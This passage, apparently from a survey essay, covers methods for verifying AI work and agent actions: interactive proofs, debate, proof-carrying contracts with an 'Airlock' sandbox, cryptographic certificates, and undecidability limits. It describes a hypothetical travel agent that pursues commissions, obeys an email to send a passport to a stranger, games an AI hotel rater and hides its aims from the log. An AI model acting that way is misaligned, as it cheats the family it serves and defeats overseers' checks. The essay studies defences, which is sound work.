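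Bob draws a random sample of proteins and sends it to both provers. Each prover reports what the two models predict for every protein and how the proteins actually interact. If the reports differ, Bob picks one difference and checks it himself by running a model or doing one experiment. This shows which prover reported a false value, and Bob relies on the other prover's report for everything else. He then chooses the model that made fewer errors on the sample.

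Bob, working alone, would need roughly 10,000 experiments to choose a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the better model's. An earlier protocol with a single untrusted prover reduces the number he must run himself to roughly 100, and with two competing provers he needs to run at most one.

A random sample is less useful when both models are very accurate. If one model errs on one protein in a million and the other on two, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain no errors. Canetti and colleagues therefore let Bob sample only from the inputs on which the two models disagree, using a protocol that prevents a dishonest prover from biasing the sample. For predictions that are either right or wrong, he can then find a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε above 0. He still makes only one query to the ground truth, but the provers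 may need to do exponential work. No general method can avoid this if certain well-known problems are as hard as researchers believe.

Bob learns from the result which model is better on the kind of protein he sampled, although both may be bad. The result depends on the provers not working together. Canetti and colleagues expect competition to keep provers honest in many cases, but the theorem assumes that one of them is honest.

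### When the computation consults a person

In these examples, a formula or an experiment settles what counts as correct. But Chen and colleagues consider a language model that writes a long legal contract, where a person judges whether each passage is right. They treat the person as an oracle, a function that one can query but not inspect. Bob wants to verify the model's work while asking the person only a few questions.

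The sum-check protocol can't do this. In its last step, Bob evaluated g at x = 10 and y = 4, although the original question was only about 0s and 1s. He could do this because he had a formula for g. A lawyer can say whether clause 17 is acceptable, but can't judge a point that doesn't correspond to any clause.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof works for every computation that consults an oracle. Suppose such a computation outputs the exclusive-or of 1,000 yes-or-no judgements. Reversing any one judgement reverses the output, so Alice only has to lie about one, and Bob would have to check nearly all of them to have a good chance of catching her.

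One way around this is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. That system may not tell the truth if lying is easier than refuting a lie. They show that a single prover is enough under either of two conditions.

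One condition is that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a result depends on 1,000 judgements and stays the same if any 5% of them change. Alice would have to falsify more than 50 judgements to change the result, and 100 random checks would catch her at least 99.4% of the time. Bob must also check that she asked the right questions, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. In the general protocol, Alice sends checksums of her questions and answers at the start and then proves that the questions Bob checks follow from the earlier answers.

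The other condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Bob can then query it at points like (10, 4), as he did with g, and one query is enough. A standard method turns any database into such a polynomial, though Bob needs a reliable way to get its value at the extra points. Chen and colleagues see this as a step towards oracles that a simple model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

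Robustness therefore matters a great deal for human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that it is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority view. This doesn't help with their example if the contract is acceptable only when every clause is. Suppose there are 1,000 clauses and five people judge each one. Alice can still hide a bad clause by reversing three of the 5,000 answers, so Bob would need more spot-checks than there are clauses. He could check a weaker claim with fewer spot-checks, such as that nearly all the clauses are acceptable.

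Taking a majority also fails when people share the same mistake. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another of the institute's research agendas, warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. If most people misjudge a clause in the same way, even a perfect protocol will confirm their mistake. The agenda also calls for a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, since we would at least like the model's best guess when nobody can check the answer. Interactive proofs don't provide this, because they test whether Alice's claim is true, not whether she believes it.

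### A proof for every action

An agent that spends money can do damage even if everything it reports is correct. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require an agent to prove, before each action, that the action will respect an agreed contract. In their main example, a family's own agent hires a travel agency's agent, which the family can't inspect. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

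- The agent commits at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A separate 300 EUR is in escrow. The agency gets it once its agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. The family doesn't have to approve the payment and can't block it. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 EUR back.

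The agency's agent runs inside an "Airlock", a sandbox whose software both sides verify by remote attestation. The Airlock holds the passport and the escrow. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and settle the contract. Each request must include a formal proof, written in Lean in this implementation. The Airlock determines what the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier statement. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the request. Otherwise, it rejects the request and returns the reason.

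To say what the agent must prove, let s be the state of the contract's records and v the part that the agent can see. Let D(s, s′) mean that the action could lead from s to s′, according to a model of the tool, and let C(s) mean that s obeys the clauses. For every state s that matches v and obeys the clauses, the agent must prove that

D(s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds whenever D(s, s′) does.

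The model has to include everything that might happen during the action, such as a timeout, a half-finished payment or a price change. At least one outcome must exist, because an action outside the model has no outcomes that could break a clause and would otherwise pass automatically.

If the agent has already committed 900 EUR and wants a room for 260, it has to prove that 1,160 is at most 2,000 and that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7. Individual payments have no limit of their own, so the agent can divide the budget as it likes. The records include the running total, so the agent can't exceed the budget through a series of payments that each look harmless. Conseca, which checks each action by itself, is vulnerable to such a series.

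In a sample session, the agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a room there. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets 5 both times, because the Airlock reuses the recorded rating. It then finds Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a room for 900 EUR. Later, an email tells it to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries, but can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate. It also asks for the 300 EUR before the visa has arrived, and fails. The Airlock refuses these requests because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, not because it detects the greed or the fraudulent email.

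Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. The contract starts in a state that obeys the clauses, and each step preserves them. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent, but it does assume that the proof checker accepts only true statements, that the models cover everything the tools can do, and that the Airlock runs as specified. The Airlock's own routine between requests must also preserve the clauses.

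Prices and messages may change while the agent works on a proof, so the Airlock takes regular readings. Each proof has to allow for everything that could change over a stated number of readings. If the deadline is near, the Airlock ends the contract itself.

The theorem guarantees that the agent won't break a clause, but not that it will arrange the trip, because an agent that does nothing for 30 days also breaks no clause.

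### From the records to the world

The clauses are about the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its real money and passport. Ciliberto and colleagues give three conditions under which a contract that holds in the records also keeps the family safe in the world. Here w is the state of the world, and ρ(w, s) means that the records s describe w correctly.

- **Fidelity:** if ρ(w, s) holds when a tool starts, it keeps holding while the tool runs. It must also hold when the contract begins. This fails if a hotel charges more than the maximum in the records.
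- **Adequacy:** ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply that w is safe. This fails if the contract leaves out something the family needs.
- **Isolation:** the agent can affect the world and the records only through requests that the Airlock carries out. This fails if the agent has its own password for the family's mailbox.

Isolation makes the other assumptions manageable because engineers can study the tools and outside services with no agent running, and their conclusions apply to every agent. If the agent had other ways to act, the tool models would have to cover everything any agent might do in those ways.

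Good engineering can establish part of fidelity. For example, the payment tool records each instruction before sending it, so the bank can't act on an instruction that is missing from the records. But the bank also has to respect the limit in each instruction. Fidelity also depends on what a record claims. "The hotel confirmed this booking on Monday" stays true if the hotel cancels on Tuesday, but "the family has a room" does not. The Airlock can verify who sent a confirmation, but it can't make the hotel honour the booking.

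Proving adequacy can be simple once someone has defined "safe". If real spending never exceeds the recorded commitments, and those never exceed 2,000 EUR, then real spending never exceeds 2,000 EUR. The family still has to decide whether this limit is the protection it wants. The three clauses allow the agent to pay for all three nights before the consulate decides on the visa. If the consulate refuses, the family gets its 300 EUR escrow back but may owe up to 2,000 EUR for rooms it can't use, even though the agent has kept every clause.

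The rating clause leaves a wider gap. No formula defines a good hotel, so when they sign, the two sides choose an "expert", here a fixed AI model with a fixed prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. They treat its ratings as the truth. If it gives a hotel an 8, the agent can prove that the rating meets the required minimum of 7, and the proof is valid even if the photos are ten years old and the reviews are fake.

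An agent with a motive to recommend a bad hotel can search for one that the expert passes by mistake. It can't keep asking about the same hotel with the same evidence until it passes, but it can ask about other hotels. Suppose the agency earns commissions from 20 bad hotels, and the expert independently gives each a 5% chance of passing by mistake. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An agent that wanted a good hotel would have no reason to keep trying bad ones. The theorem covers only the comparison between the recorded rating and 7, so it applies equally to both agents, even though the quality of the family's hotel depends on which one it hired.

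### Certificates attached to actions

A cryptographic version of this idea can keep the agent's data private. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a rule into an expression that is 0 when an action satisfies the rule and positive when it doesn't. The rule "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², "A and B" becomes A + B, and "A or B" becomes A × B. No value is negative, so a sum is 0 only if both parts are.

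Take the rule that the new total must equal the old total plus the price, and that the recipient must be the consulate unless the document isn't a passport. Let t be the new total, u the old one and p the price. Let r be the recipient's number, with 7 for the consulate, and let d be 1 for a passport and 0 for anything else. The rule becomes

(t − u − p)² + (r − 7)² × d².

If the agent books a 260 EUR room after spending 900, reports a total of 1,160 and sends no passport, the result is 0. If it reports 1,100 instead, the result is 60² = 3,600. If it reports the right total but sends the passport to recipient 5, the result is 4. Limits such as "at most 2,000" need a separate test that gives 0 or 1.

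The agent attaches a succinct cryptographic proof that the expression is 0, and whoever receives the request checks it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the recipient can check it without seeing how much the family has spent. But if the old total is secret, something has to show that it is the real one, such as a commitment from the bank. Otherwise the agent could make up a total that satisfies the equation.

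A rejected certificate doesn't show that an action is wrong. Gabbay gives the example of a table that correctly records 2² = 4 but fails the check because it leaves out the step 2¹ = 2, on which the calculation depends. An agent in the Airlock can likewise fail to prove that a harmless action is allowed, because the tool models include outcomes that would never happen.

Gabbay states that a certificate doesn't show that the rule was well chosen or that the program translating rules into polynomials has no bugs. The scheme is still a proposal, and its cryptographic implementation is in progress. It also lacks an account of how satisfying a rule protects anything in the world. Ciliberto and colleagues give one in terms of fidelity, adequacy and isolation.

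### Limits on testing what an agent will do

The family cannot learn from any of these methods what the agent is trying to achieve. A test that could determine from any agent's program whether it would always behave safely would partly answer this, but Rice's theorem (1953) rules it out. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

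To see why, suppose the test existed, and that an agent that does nothing counts as safe. For any program M, we could build an agent that runs M and does something harmful if M finishes. This agent is unsafe exactly when M finishes, so the test would determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to agents that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next rewrite will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The paper also shows that, although an algorithm can check any single finite system by exhaustive search, none can decide in general whether a property holds for finite systems of every size.

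These theorems apply to tests that must work for every program, but a designer needs a proof for only one. The agent built around M was constructed to be hard to judge, and a designer can choose a program that is easier to analyse. Proof-carrying contracts avoid the problem in a similar way, by requiring the agent to prove that an action is safe so that the Airlock doesn't have to work that out itself.

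The theorem doesn't establish Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have an algorithmic certificate of lasting safety. A program could rewrite itself every night to alternate between greeting users in French and in English. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet a short proof would show that it will never do anything except greet people. Researchers working on tiling theorems look for similar proofs about much more capable agents.

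A neural network of fixed size that reads a limited amount of text is a single finite system, so the main obstacle to proving how it behaves is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. If it reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs, too many for any computer to try. A proof would have to use some structure in the network to avoid checking most of them.

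Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that even single cases can be too complex to verify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that once n is large enough, a given sound proof system can never prove that a case both obeys the policy and has complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a case and print it, so the case would have low complexity.

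Hasan infers that no verifier can certify every complex case that obeys the policy. But a verifier can prove that a case obeys the policy without proving anything about its complexity. A payment of 260 EUR with a million random digits in its reference field is extremely complex, but anyone can see that it is below 2,000 EUR. Hasan sensibly recommends that each case carry its own proof, but this wouldn't get around a real limit of this kind, because nobody could attach a proof to a case if the proof system contained none for it.

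Concealment is a more serious problem for people who inspect trained models. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can have properties that no efficient inspection reveals. AISI lists later work on when people can defend against such hidden behaviour.

### Where the chain from program to aims breaks

For some agents, the family could follow the whole chain. Suppose a chess program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Someone could prove from its code that it does this, and attestation could show that this code is running. "It aims for the highest score" then has an exact meaning, because the designer wrote the aim into a part of the program that others can find and read.

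If the travel agency's agent is a language model, the family can't prove what it wants, even with the complete program. Attestation can confirm every one of the model's parameters, but nobody knows which statement about those parameters would mean "it wants to earn commissions", so there is no statement to prove. Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle, since the family has only one model to examine.

The family could try to infer the agent's aims from its conduct, but an enforced contract removes much of the evidence. Suppose the family thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent would cheat if it could. If cheats would break a clause half the time when nothing stopped them, then a trip without violations would reduce that chance to

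(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.15/0.85,

or about 18%. Inside the Airlock, honest agents and cheats both keep every clause, so a trip without violations leaves the chance at 30%. The stronger the guarantee for any agent whatever, the less the family learns from seeing it hold.

Refused requests would be more informative, but the log that both sides can read contains only the requests that the Airlock accepted. In the sample session, the Airlock refused the agent's requests to book an unrated hotel that pays a commission, to send the passport to a stranger, and to collect its fee early. Even if the log included these, the passport request shows that the agent was gullible, not that it was greedy, and an agent that expected people to read the log could avoid making revealing requests. The family could also look at the agent's choices among permitted actions, such as whether it keeps booking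 hotels that pay a commission, but a patient cheat could avoid that pattern too.

For a three-night trip, the family can manage without knowing the agent's aims, because a few clauses cover most of what could go wrong. An agent that builds a more capable successor can't rely on clauses in the same way, because it can't foresee everything the successor's plans would have to avoid.
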